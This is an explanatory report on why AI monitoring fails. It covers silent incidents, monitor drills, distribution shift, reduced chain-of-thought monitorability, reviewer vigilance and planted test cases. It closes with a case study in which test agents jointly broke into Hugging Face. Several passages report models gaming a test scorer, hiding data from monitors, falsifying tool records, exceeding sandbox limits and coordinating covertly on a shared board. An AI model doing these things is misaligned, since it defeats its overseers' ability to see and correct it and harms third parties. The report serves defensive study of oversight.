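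### How often AI incidents raise no alert

*Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) attempts to count silent failures in AI systems. It covers 36 incidents from verifiable public sources, such as court documents, regulatory filings and company reports. In 19 of them (53%), no monitoring alert fired, and people discovered the problem through an audit, a manual review or a user's complaint.

| Kind of failure | Public incidents | Silent |
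|---|---|---|
| Safety and compliance, such as invented legal citations | 13 | 8 |
| Connection between the model and other software | 10 | 4 |
| Evaluation, where the measurements themselves are wrong | 5 | 5 |
| Change in the model's behaviour | 4 | 2 |
| Infrastructure, such as a server running out of memory | 4 | 0 |

The pattern is plausible because a server that runs out of memory produces error messages, while a chatbot that invents a company policy produces a normal-looking answer. Software monitoring usually checks whether a system responds and how fast, and neither check would reveal a false answer.

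The 53% describes only the incidents in the dataset, not AI failures in general. Incidents reach courts and regulators because they caused serious harm, and one that an alert stopped within minutes is unlikely to become public. The absence of such incidents probably raises the silent share. Failures that were never noticed are also missing, which lowers the share, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

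The result also depends on definitions. Bajaj counts all five evaluation failures as silent by definition, and without them the figure is 14 of 31, or 45%. The sources include the inquiry into Horizon, a British Post Office accounting system from 1999 that few people would call AI. One person labelled all the incidents. A second expert labelled 20 of them and agreed every time on the kind of failure, but this check did not cover whether the failure was silent.

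The distinction between incidental and structural blindness is more useful than the percentage. Blindness is incidental if the available data could have revealed the failure but nobody had installed the right monitor, and structural if no measurement of that data could have revealed it. Bajaj judges that most of the failures in three of the categories (evaluation, changed behaviour and connections to other software) were incidental. In the earlier list of five failures, these count as monitors that were never installed.

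The dataset contains little evidence about monitors that are cut off from people. Bajaj has a category for operational failures, which includes alerts that reach the wrong team or no team, but found no public incident to put in it. The six examples in that category are all composites that Bajaj constructed from patterns in companies' failures, and the count of 36 excludes them.

### Checking that monitoring still works

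The simplest remedy is a heartbeat, a regular signal that the monitor is still running. For example, the monitor could send a short message every minute, and a separate program could alert someone if three in a row are missing.

A heartbeat shows only that the monitor's program is running. The program may be reading an empty log, or its alerts may be going to an abandoned inbox. A more informative heartbeat includes the number of sessions examined, which the developer can compare with an independent count, such as the billing system's. If customers paid for a million sessions and the monitor examined 940,000, it missed 60,000. The comparison can reveal that a monitor is overloaded, and sometimes that one was never installed, but it can't reveal agents that appear in neither count. Someone also has to check the program that receives the heartbeat.

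In an end-to-end drill, the developer feeds a harmless test event to the sensor, then checks whether the person on duty receives an alert and knows what to do. The drill can reveal a monitor that is switched off or disconnected, even if its heartbeat looks normal. Bajaj recommends testing the escalation path this way.

The interval between drills determines how long a silent failure can last. If a monitor fails once a year on average, and only the next drill reveals it, then with monthly drills the monitor will be out of service for about 15 days a year, or 4% of the time. Weekly drills reduce this to about 1%. Passing a few drills is weak evidence that a monitor is reliable. If the monitor has the same chance of failing each drill, 12 passes in a row are compatible with a failure rate of up to 22% at 95% confidence.

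A drill tests only the conditions under which it takes place. One held on a quiet weekday does not show whether alerts will get through at night or during an attack that floods the monitor with data. Four months before 7 October, an Israeli brigade had practised its response to a raid on the Paga outpost, but the army had never practised for an attack on the Nahal Oz base, where the lookouts worked. A drill with an obvious test event also does not show how many real cases the monitor would recognise. Measuring that requires planted examples of varied difficulty.

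Separate logs help after a monitor has failed. The developer sends a second copy of the activity records to storage that the agents, and ideally the engineers who run them, cannot alter. Reviewers can then find what the monitor missed, as Anthropic did when it searched its old test runs. Comparing the two copies can also reveal tampering. But a log can shorten a detection delay only if someone reads it, and it omits anything the original sensor failed to record. Making a complete second copy is also a large job when logs are scattered over many systems, which Rao and colleagues list as a common difficulty.

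The strictest remedy is a rule that work stops when monitoring does. An agent loses access to its tools unless it has a recent confirmation from its monitor. This limits the harm during a known outage and gives engineers a strong reason to repair the monitor. OpenAI plans something similar, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored*. It intends to require a safety case, a documented argument that the monitoring is adequate, for every category of workload, and to automatically terminate any workload that falls short. How well this works will depend on how the company checks that the documented monitoring is running.

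The rule only works if someone detects the failure, so it depends on the heartbeat and the drills. It also turns every outage of the monitor into an outage of the product. A monitor that works 99.9% of the time would stop the agents for almost nine hours a year. If the agents need two such monitors and the outages don't overlap, they stop for about 17.5 hours. People under pressure to finish their work will want exceptions, and each exception has the same effect as switching the monitor off.

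Stopping an agent can cause damage, for instance if it is halfway through moving a database. The developer can reduce this risk by having the agent finish or reverse the current step under a person's supervision before it loses access.

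## Monitors and reviewers that miss unfamiliar cases

A monitor can pass every drill and still catch much less harm in deployment than its developer expected from the tests. The usual reason is distribution shift, a difference between the cases the developer used to build or test the monitor and the cases that occur in deployment.

Suppose a monitor gives each session a suspicion score, and the scores of harmless sessions follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The developer sets the threshold at 3.09, so the monitor flags 0.1% of harmless sessions. The developer's known examples of harm have the same spread but a mean of 4.74, so the monitor flags 95% of them. Users then find a new kind of misuse that looks more like ordinary work and scores 2.84 on average, with the same spread. The monitor flags only 40% of these sessions, although it is running as designed.

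If half of all harmful sessions are of the new kind, overall recall is

(0.5 × 95%) + (0.5 × 40%) = 67.5%

Suppose a monitor catches 95% of familiar harmful sessions and 40% of new ones. Its overall recall is 89.5% if one in ten harmful sessions is new, and 45.5% if nine in ten are. The developer usually doesn't know this share, and the alerts understate it. Out of 100 harmful sessions, 50 of them new, the monitor catches 47.5 familiar ones and 20 new ones on average, so new cases make up only 30% of the catches but 92% of the misses. A developer who builds the next test from sessions the monitor has caught will overestimate its recall, because its recall on those sessions is 100%.

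To catch 95% of the new kind, the developer would have to lower the threshold to about 1.19, and the monitor would then flag 11.7% of harmless sessions. In the deployment with a million sessions a day, false alerts would rise from about 1,000 to 117,000 a day.

### Probes and classifiers on new data

Some recent evidence on distribution shift concerns activation probes, which are small classifiers that take as input the numbers a language model computes internally (its activations) instead of the text it writes. Probes add little computation because the model already computes those numbers.

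*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) tested probes for detecting high-stakes conversations, in which a mistake could seriously harm the user. The researchers trained the probes on synthetic conversations and tested them on varied real-world datasets that differed from the training data. The probes' mean AUROC was above 0.91, comparable to that of medium-sized language models used as monitors. AUROC is the chance that a probe scores a random high-stakes conversation higher than a random ordinary one, so guessing would give 0.5.

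This is good evidence that a probe can learn a concept from invented examples and detect it in real ones. It is weaker evidence about new kinds of harm, because the probes looked for the same concept in both sets of data. A probe with a high AUROC can also have low recall when false alarms must be rare. If the scores for positive and negative cases followed bell curves of equal spread, an AUROC of 0.91 would mean a recall of about 60% at a false alarm rate of 5%, but only about 12% at 0.1%. The researchers recommend using probes as a first check that passes suspicious cases to a more expensive monitor, so that the probes can have a higher false alarm rate.

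A developer facing a new harm will have few examples of it. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) reports encouraging results from training probes on very few positive examples and many negative ones. One task was spam detection, which the researchers call relatively simple for modern language models, and they warn that success there does not guarantee that the method would detect new and complex misbehaviour. When they used a language model to generate more spam examples, some were nearly identical. A model that barely understands a new kind of misbehaviour may produce equally repetitive examples of it.

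*Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) found that probes generalised well when the researchers added a prompt about the task before reading the activations. The ranking of methods still varied between datasets, particularly for judging whether a text was positive or negative, so a developer can't assume that the best probe for one harm will be the best for another.

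Language models that read whole sessions may transfer better to unfamiliar cases. In the StepShield comparison, a language model did well on harmful runs built from incident patterns that the researchers had not used before. But those patterns came from the same catalogue as the others, and the model's training data may have included similar incidents, so the patterns were not necessarily new to the model.

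### When a new model writes less of its reasoning down

A monitor can also lose recall when the developer replaces the model it watches. Chain-of-thought monitoring is particularly vulnerable because it depends on how much of its reasoning a model writes down. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) called it a fragile opportunity and noted that nobody knew how readable a model's reasoning must be to ensure safety in a given use.

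OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and stated in its *Safety overview* (2026) that the model was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was less likely to include incriminating information in its written reasoning and better able to control what it wrote there.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the tests, in which each model performed a task and a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, answered a question about what the first had done, such as whether a hint had influenced its answer or whether it had cheated. The researchers compared the second model's answers with known labels and scored how well they identified both positive and negative cases. They repeated this with three different views of the first model's activity.

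| What the monitor could read besides the task | Astra's score compared with GPT-5.6 Sol's |
|---|---|
| Written reasoning only | Lower at most lengths of reasoning, with a smaller gap when the reasoning was long |
| Actions and outputs only | Higher |
| Reasoning, actions and outputs | Lower at most lengths |

The last row matters most in practice, because OpenAI's live monitor for Astra reads all three. The decline happened mainly because Astra wrote shorter reasoning and more often wrote almost none. Its wording could also be less revealing. In a test with impossible coding tasks, Astra often described its workaround as ordinary code organisation, while GPT-5.6 Sol more openly described it as a way around the rules. In one health test, information the researchers added changed Astra's answers, but in its reasoning Astra justified them on grounds that appeared independent of that information.

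The higher score for actions is partly good news, because some of Astra's final answers cited the researchers' hints more openly. But in a test where both models smuggled out the same confidential figures, Astra scored better because it hid them in conspicuous code comments, while GPT-5.6 Sol used subtler methods such as acrostics. OpenAI did not find that Astra was any less intent on hiding the data. A future model that hid it better would score lower again.

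OpenAI points out that its most worrying findings come from tests in which it told Astra to evade monitoring, and that overall Astra breaks safety restrictions less often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI simulated 54,218 internal coding tasks with each model, its monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. But the monitor judged misbehaviour from the models' reasoning, so it could also have flagged Astra less often because it missed a larger share of Astra's misbehaviour. That would explain the whole difference only if the share it caught had fallen by about half, for example from 80% to 37%. Other tests suggest that at least some of the improvement is real. In simulated workplace applications, the rate of unwanted outcomes such as unauthorised transactions and data leaks fell from 18.8% to 3.4%.

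Fortune (2026) reports that Astra's use of looped transformers alarmed several experts. This design runs data through the same layers repeatedly, so the model can do more computation between the words it writes. The experts mainly feared that other companies would take the technique further until nobody could read a model's reasoning. OpenAI is quite confident that the design did not cause Astra's greater control over its reasoning, but it is still investigating what did.

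A developer can track such changes before relying on a new model. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes measuring how well a human could monitor a model's reasoning, as an early warning that monitoring is getting harder. This could reveal missing or illegible reasoning, but not the problem in the health test, because the measure does not check whether readable reasoning is the model's real reasoning. OpenAI is also studying activation monitoring as an alternative, although the evidence on probes for unfamiliar misbehaviour is still limited.

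### People who watch for a long time

Human reviewers can notice things no one programmed a monitor to find, but they also miss unfamiliar and rare cases. The psychologist Norman Mackworth ran the oldest experiments on this in the 1940s, when he studied radar operators' missed signals for Britain's Royal Air Force. His volunteers watched a pointer move around a dial in regular steps and had to report occasional double steps. Their accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half-hour and then more slowly over the rest of a two-hour session.

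*The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reviews the 75 years of research that followed. Mackworth found that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decline, while urging people to pay attention had no effect. Researchers still disagree about what causes the decline. Observers may become worse at distinguishing signals from everything else, or they may demand stronger evidence before reporting a signal, in which case false alarms should fall along with detections. Or they may stop attending for a while, which also reduces both detections and false alarms and is hard to separate from the other two explanations.

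The clock experiments apply more directly to someone who watches an agent live and has to stop it in time than to someone reading stored alerts. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that vigilance experiments use signals that soon disappear, while a person screening images can look at each for as long as they like. A reviewer whose mind wanders can reread a session, but only if they notice the lapse. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, studied 60 people searching for rare or common targets and attributed most misses of rare targets to mind wandering.

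### People who rarely see a real case

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had volunteers search cluttered images somewhat like those airport screeners see. The volunteers missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. The researchers suggested that people stop searching sooner after repeatedly answering "nothing there" and being right.

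Fleck and Mitroff, in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007), thought that many volunteers had seen the target but pressed the wrong key out of habit. They repeated the experiment with 20 people and let half of them correct their previous answer.

| Images with a target | Missed without corrections | Missed with corrections |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 10% |
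| 2% | 31% | 10% |

Letting people correct their responses removed most of the effect, so a reviewer should be able to reopen an alert they have just closed. This may not work for hard cases, though. *Influence of being videotaped on the prevalence effect during visual search* cites later experiments in which corrections made only a marginal difference when the search was difficult. Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013) found in *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners* that trained observers also miss rare targets, so training does not remove the effect.

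For unfamiliar harms, the rarity of each kind matters as well as the rarity of harm overall. *The ultra-rare-item effect* (Mitroff and Biggs, 2014) used data from millions of searches in a phone game where players look for banned items in simulated X-rays of luggage. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. A reviewer who sees attempted fraud every day may overlook the year's only case of an agent copying its own files elsewhere. The game does not prove this, because its players risked nothing by missing an item and some rare items may have been harder to see.

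AI reviewers see alerts rather than raw traffic, so how rare harmful sessions are among the cases they review depends on the monitor's precision. In the earlier example, reviewers receive nine true alerts among 1,009 from the first monitor, or 8.1 among 18 after the second check. If reviewers had the miss rates Wolfe and his colleagues measured in 2005, they would recognise 6.3 harmful sessions a day without the second check and 7.5 with it. They would find more harmful sessions even though the second check discards some true alerts.

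The actual gain could be much smaller. Laboratory volunteers spend seconds on each image, while a reviewer who reads 200 sessions in a working day has more than two minutes for each. Radiologists also work slowly, and Fleck and Mitroff cite a large study that found no significant effect of rarity on radiologists' accuracy. The laboratory results are therefore most relevant to reviewers who have a long queue and spend only seconds on each alert.

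### Alarm fatigue

Hospitals provide some evidence on Axelsson's untested belief that people learn to ignore a detector that is usually wrong. Alarm fatigue is a decline in people's response to alarms after they hear too many. *Detecting False Alarms by Analyzing Alarm-Context Information* cites studies in which 80% to 99% of hospital alarms were false or clinically insignificant. The first monitor in the example, with 99.1% false alerts, would be at the top of that range.

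Such figures depend on what counts as a useful alarm. *Coping strategies of intensive care units nurses in alarm management* cites one count of 950 to 987 alarms per patient per day, of which 70.8% were valid and 15.3% false. *Determining Factors of Alarm Fatigue among Nurses in Intensive Care Units* reports that 5% to 13% of alarms lead to a clinical response. All these figures could be accurate, because a monitor may correctly report a low heart rate that recovers before a nurse needs to act. A developer should also count alerts that are correct but require no action, since they take up reviewers' attention too.

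Some of the evidence that alarm fatigue changes behaviour consists of nurses' opinions rather than measurements of missed alarms. *Impact of Alarm Fatigue on the Work of Nurses*, a systematic review, reports a survey in which 93% of nurses said that alarm fatigue may lead people to silence or ignore alarms, and 81% blamed the fatigue on too many false alarms. *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management* cites a US Food and Drug Administration count of 237 deaths from neglected alarms between 2002 and 2004. The count shows that neglecting alarms can be fatal, but not how many of these alarms staff neglected because of fatigue.

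In an AI company, the closest parallel to a nurse interrupted by alarms is an on-call engineer whose phone interrupts other work. A reviewer whose whole job is to read a queue has no competing work, but can still start closing alerts without reading them properly. The reviewer also has a stronger reason to guess than a nurse does, because judging one alert may require reading hundreds of steps, while a nurse can often check an alarm by looking at the patient.

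### Planted examples

A developer can plant harmful cases to find out how many its reviewers miss. Airports do this with threat image projection, which adds a stored X-ray image of a gun or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag. If the screener reports it, the system reveals that the threat was fictional. Airports record the share of planted threats that each screener finds, and many retrain screeners who score too low.

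A developer could similarly mix invented harmful sessions into the reviewers' queue, while making sure nobody closes a real account because of one. If reviewers catch 88 out of 100, their recall on such cases is probably between 80% and 93%. Sessions planted in the queue test only the reviewers, so to test the automated monitor too, the developer has to plant them where the sensor records activity.

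Planted cases are useful only if they look real. For *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) asked 51 screeners to rate 600 planted images from an airport where the average detection rate was 88%. The screeners judged that 34% contained a visible flaw or an implausible scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. They found such problems in 65% of images in which the system had added the threat to loose items in a tray, but only 8% of those with a bag.

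In the worst case, screeners caught all of those unrealistic images because they looked fake, and their detection rate on the realistic ones was (0.88 − 0.34) / 0.66, or about 82%. Invented AI sessions could have similar flaws, such as an account with no history. They can also be too alike. If reviewers catch all of 100 independent planted sessions, their miss rate is at most about 3% at 95% confidence. If the 100 sessions are close variants of ten stories, they provide little more evidence than ten tests, and the limit rises to about 26%.

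Planting cases can also improve recall by making harm seem less rare. A developer would have to plant about 102 cases a day to raise the share of harmful sessions among the first monitor's alerts to 10%. Reading the planted cases would take one reviewer about half a day.

*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea in the laboratory. In the first experiment, 102 students looked for a letter T among similar shapes, and 10% of the real trials contained a T. Adding 50 planted trials with feedback to 250 real ones increased the share of real targets the students found, without a significant rise in false alarms.

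The main limit of the method appeared in the second experiment, in which 160 participants searched for a T or an O and the researchers varied how often each letter appeared in the planted trials. Detection of a letter improved more when the researchers planted it more often. It improved slightly for a letter that made up 20% of the planted targets, but not at all for one they never planted. Eye tracking in a third experiment suggested why. Participants did not examine significantly more items when the researchers planted targets, but they looked first at items resembling the letter planted most often.

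Planting only known harms may therefore leave reviewers no better at noticing new ones, even though their rising scores make them look better at it. It is safer to plant many kinds of cases, including some that no one has described to the reviewers. Another approach is to teach reviewers what harmless activity looks like. *Improved X-ray baggage screening sensitivity with ‘targetless’ search training* found that novices taught to recognise 14 categories of permitted items could then search simulated baggage effectively for threats. This approach needs no list of threats, but legitimate activity in an AI deployment is far more varied than the contents of a cabin bag.

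Planting test cases is also not always better than the alternatives. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies that Wolfe's group tested. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped people find rare ones, and these also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserted test cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people read each image. A developer with limited staff should therefore weigh the time spent on planted cases against the benefit of a second reader.

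### Can anyone measure recall on a truly new harm?

A developer can plant or test only cases that someone has thought of, so no test can measure recall on harms that nobody has imagined. Recall can also be unknown for a category that the developer has defined. In OpenAI's monitoring of internal coding work, the most serious level is for actions that form part of a broader misaligned plan. According to OpenAI, the monitor has assigned that level only in false positives and synthetic tests, so its recall on real cases is unknown.

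The best available way to test a monitor on unfamiliar harms is to treat known harms as if they were new. The developer removes one whole category, such as data theft, from everything used to build the monitor, including the training examples, the written instructions and the cases used to set the threshold. They then measure recall on the missing category, put it back, and repeat the process with the next one. Testing on randomly chosen examples from every category would not show how well the monitor catches unfamiliar harms, because it would have learned from cases similar to each test case.

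Suppose a monitor has 95% recall on familiar cases, but when five categories are held back in turn, its recall on them is 85%, 70%, 50%, 35% and 10%. The average of 50% is a better estimate than 95% of its recall on the next new harm, but the spread matters as much. However many sessions each category contains, the developer has sampled only five categories. Even if the next category is no more unusual than these were, the monitor has a one in six chance of doing worse on it than on any of the five.

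OpenAI used a related method to test a model rather than a monitor, checking whether Astra refuses dangerous requests. Half of the prompts in its fixed tests came from an automated attacker that had produced none of the training data, and Astra still refused at high rates. OpenAI did not hold back a category of harm, and the prompts still concerned biology, violence and cybersecurity, so the result is evidence about new ways of asking for familiar kinds of help.

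Holding back a category of harm is a weaker test if the monitor is a language model. Its original training probably included text about data theft, and the developer can't easily remove that knowledge. A category also stops being new once the developer uses the results to improve the monitor. The score on held-back categories is therefore likely to overstate how well the monitor would detect a harm that differs from everything on the list.

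A developer can also test a monitor on real incidents by storing each version and, when someone discovers a new kind of harm, running the version from before the discovery on the new cases. OpenAI did something similar when it ran its existing review system over the July transcripts. Such tests omit harms that nobody has discovered, and they overstate recall if the monitor itself found the harm. Careful review of random sessions reduces that bias, but it depends on reviewers recognising something they have never seen. The objection is therefore correct about harms that escape every monitor and every reviewer. For other harms, a developer can at least publish recall on held-back categories next to recall on familiar ones, so that nobody mistakes the second figure for the first.

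## Warnings that were received and set aside

A monitor that detects every case of harmful activity prevents none of it if the people who receive the alerts let it continue. Historians and intelligence officers have studied this kind of failure since Japan attacked Pearl Harbor on 7 December 1941. OpenAI's staff also had warnings before the Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026, the earliest about six weeks ahead.

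### Signals and noise at Pearl Harbor

American officials had several indications that Japan was about to attack. The Hoover Institution lists the following:

- In March 1941, a report said that Japan might open a war with a surprise attack on Oahu, the island where Pearl Harbor lies.
- A week before the attack, an analyst concluded from changes in Japanese radio traffic that a large operation was under way.
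- On 3 December, Washington learned that Japanese diplomatic posts were to destroy their codes and secret documents.
- On 6 December, the FBI saw members of the Japanese consulate in Honolulu burning papers.
- Hours before the attack, an American destroyer identified a Japanese submarine in the harbour.

Roberta Wohlstetter, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, argued in *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962) that these warnings were much harder to recognise at the time than a list of them suggests. The Pentagon initially classified the book, according to RAND's *Roberta Wohlstetter* (2019), so for a while she could not read her own research.

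For Wohlstetter, a signal is evidence that points to a particular danger, and noise is all the other evidence competing with it for attention. Much of the noise in 1941 was reasonable information about other dangers, unlike the random noise engineers deal with. History News Network's *Roberta Wohlstetter* mentions intelligence that pointed to Siberia, the Panama Canal and the Philippines. Japan attacked the Philippines a few hours after Pearl Harbor, so a report about the Philippines was noise to an officer defending Hawaii and a signal to one defending Manila.

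Some of the true signals also gave little indication of where the attack would come. Suppose officials thought the Philippines four times as likely a target as Hawaii, and expected Japanese diplomats to burn their codes before an attack on either. News of the burning would raise their estimate of the chance of war, but they would still think the Philippines four times as likely a target. Of the five items in the list, only the March report and the submarine pointed clearly to Hawaii, but the report gave no date and the submarine left only hours to respond.

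Wohlstetter also found that earlier false alarms had made officials less responsive, and that secrecy and barriers between offices kept analysts from putting the evidence together. Suppose the probability of an attack is 2% before any reports arrive, and four offices each receive a different report that is three times as likely if an attack is coming as if one isn't. An office that knows only its own report will put the probability at about 6%. Someone who has all four will put it at about 62%, if the reports are independent. If all four repeat the same source, the probability is still only about 6%. Analysts therefore need to know where reports come from, but secrecy rules usually protect that information.

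Other writers put more weight on what officials believed. Northridge's *Pearl Harbor*, an article the CIA declassified in 1993, discusses how national stereotypes and wishful thinking affect an intelligence officer's views. History News Network adds that American planners found it hard to believe that Japan would start a war it could not hope to win. Scattered reports and mistaken beliefs can both play a part, but they call for different remedies. Sharing reports helps when each office has only one of them, but much less when every reader has the same mistaken belief, as Israeli intelligence did before the 1973 war.

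The economist Thomas Schelling, who wrote the foreword to Wohlstetter's book, listed causes of surprise that can occur without noise or a false belief. SKMurphy's *Thomas Schelling on Strategic Surprise* (2018) quotes him on dangers that everyone assumes somebody else is handling, and on people who cannot act "until they are sure it is the occasion", when it is usually too late.

Waiting to be sure is often a mistake even when the evidence is weak. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, a mathematical study of Pearl Harbor, treats the analyst's problem as a choice between alerting a decision maker now and waiting to learn more. In a simple version, acting costs *C*, and if the danger is real it prevents a loss of *L*. If the danger has probability *p*, acting is worthwhile when

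*p* > *C* / *L*

If pausing an AI test costs $100,000 and would prevent a break-in that costs $10 million, the developer should pause whenever the probability of a break-in is above 1%. Waiting can still be sensible if better evidence will arrive soon and a break-in is unlikely before then.

### The Hugging Face intrusion as a series of decisions

The agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. OpenAI meant each agent to work in isolation, but all of them could download software from the same internal server. In May, during earlier training runs, agents had begun leaving each other messages on that server. OpenAI describes the following warnings and responses.

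| Date | What people saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | OpenAI has not described any response |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert, which responders traced to agents in an ExploitGym run that were using the message board and moving through the network | On-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop |
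| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that agents had gained administrator access to the server | OpenAI took the server offline, fixed the flaws it had found and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion that had lasted from 11 to 13 July | The next day, OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether its own data were affected |
| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual use of the server's credentials | OpenAI stopped the tests and linked them to the intrusion on 20 July |

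People at OpenAI knew about the message board in May and again on 27 June. But OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that neither the board's existence nor its significance was apparent to the leaders who handled the compromise on 5 July. One team knew in late May that models were reaching the internet, but the people who later had to decide whether to restart the tests did not have that team's evidence. The Next Web's statement that OpenAI "knew in late May" is therefore too broad.

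Without it, they could reasonably treat the compromise as a server fault. They removed the shared password, blocked the vulnerable functions and rebuilt the machine, which happened to erase the message board. But the agents' behaviour had not changed. The research model behind most of the intrusion had been in training while the earlier board was running, and on 8 July its agents found another way to leave messages on the rebuilt server. Leaders who knew about the earlier board would have had a reason to ask whether the agents would start another one.

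On 27 June, the responders knew about the message board but apparently not how far the agents had got. The agents had gained administrator access the day before, and OpenAI reports finding evidence of this only on 5 July. The company has not explained why the on-call staff let the run continue. They may have done so because ExploitGym asks agents to attack software, which would make apparent attacks seem normal. If so, the hundreds of agents attacking their assigned targets were noise in Wohlstetter's sense, and made it harder to notice those attacking something else.

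The evidence was also split between two companies. Hugging Face's investigators had found the name of OpenAI's server in their records, while OpenAI had the agents' logs. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a possible victim itself. Three days later, it connected the agents to the intrusion after finding Hugging Face passwords among files they had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the passwords because of the intrusion.

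Even after the alert that ended the incident, which came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, responders did not begin to stop the tests until 17:37. During those five and a half hours, agents read 956 stored secrets, including the monitoring tool's own credentials, and created a new administrator account.

The record supports Wohlstetter's point about scattered evidence better than her other two. Noise is a plausible explanation for the decision on 27 June, but nobody has published the staff's reasons. No public evidence shows whether earlier false alarms had made the staff less responsive.

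### Monitoring that covered other work

The agents' written reasoning contained much clearer evidence than the network alerts. OpenAI found that the models wrote very explicitly in their reasoning about trying to deceive the test's automated scorer, and it reports that one agent described the attack on Hugging Face as "arguably unauthorized". Greenblatt reports that the agents wanted to falsify the records of their actions but showed no interest in falsifying their reasoning.

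OpenAI was already using chain-of-thought monitoring, but had focused it on its models' internal coding work rather than on research workloads such as training runs and tests. This made some sense because coding agents work in the company's real systems, while test agents were supposed to stay inside an isolated environment. But the usual safeguards were switched off for the test, so much depended on that isolation. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, concludes that the monitoring was inadequate and failed to alert the researchers running the test.

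OpenAI says it has since extended chain-of-thought monitoring to the training and testing of its most advanced models, and aims to cover every workload where a model has access to tools. This closes the gap that mattered in July, but it requires much more computing and produces many more alerts for people to judge.

### What METR and Redwood could check

OpenAI invited two organisations that study risks from AI, METR and Redwood Research, to examine how the agents had behaved. Two METR staff members and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI over three visits in July and August. They spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers and analysed about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the main message board.

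Greenblatt reports that roughly 1,200 agents, including the 700 that joined the attack, posted more than 70,000 messages and files on the board between 8 and 13 July. More than 50 agents had found the board within a few hours of the first message, and over 90% of the 533 agents active on it during the attack soon took part. The investigators concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's scorer worked so that they could fool it. The agents already knew how to produce the answers without solving the tasks.

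The return visits gave the investigators a much broader view of the evidence than a two-day visit would have. OpenAI had first provided about 285 transcripts, which it selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the investigators pointed out the gaps, OpenAI gave them another 1,196, some of them duplicates, from a broader search for agents that had used the board.

The investigation still cannot confirm the history of missed warnings. OpenAI limited the review to 26 June to 13 July, which excludes the sighting in May and the alert of 19 July. The agreed questions did not cover how well the company's safeguards had worked, how it had investigated the incident or whether its planned changes would help. The decisions of 27 June and 5 to 7 July fall within the review period, but only OpenAI has publicly described them. *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem*, a commentary posted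 on the forum LessWrong, adds that outsiders know very little about the final attack on OpenAI's own systems, the event that led the company to discover everything else.

The investigators could not run the research model that led the attack, and had to request data instead of searching OpenAI's systems themselves. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but they state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it. They accepted no payment, but used about $400,000 worth of free computing from the company. They acknowledge that their wish not to discourage other developers from inviting outside investigators affected some of their drafting choices, but they stand by their findings.

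Because the transcripts were so long, the investigators delegated most of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. There is no evidence that this distorted the results, but using a different model would have made the review more independent.

The two reports also seem to disagree about how reliable the records are. OpenAI states that it observed attempts to falsify tool records, but that none affected the logs its graders and monitors see. Greenblatt reports that about 7% of the transcripts OpenAI supplied contained falsified outputs, all of them small tests. Both statements could be true if OpenAI's monitors read a different record from the one it gave the investigators. If the monitors read the same record, agents have already altered what a monitor sees.

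### Would the present monitoring have caught it?

OpenAI claims that if its present chain-of-thought monitoring had been running in July, it would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. The company's timeline makes this plausible. Agents started the new message board at 16:01 UTC on 8 July and first obtained confidential data from Hugging Face's servers at 04:38 on 11 July, about 60 hours later. The monitor could have taken 36 hours to detect the board and still given a day's warning.

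The monitor also had many chances to raise an alert. If it had only a 10% chance of flagging any one agent that used the board, and those chances were independent, the probability of at least one alert across 50 agents would be 99.5% (1 − 0.9⁵⁰). The chances would not be independent in practice, because a monitor that misinterpreted one agent's messages might misinterpret them all. But the agents were so open in their reasoning that such a mistake seems unlikely.

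The claim is still OpenAI's own judgement, made after the incident. OpenAI does not describe how it tested the claim, and the METR and Redwood investigation did not cover OpenAI's plans. For its review of past transcripts, OpenAI also used what it had learned from the incident to improve a monitor's recall on the kinds of behaviour involved. If the live monitor includes those improvements, a test on the July transcripts measures its recall only on behaviour it has already been improved to detect.

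OpenAI has not said how often the monitor would have paged the security team in an ordinary week. A monitor that paged the team every hour would also have paged it more than a day before the breach, so the early page alone doesn't show that the monitor would have been useful.

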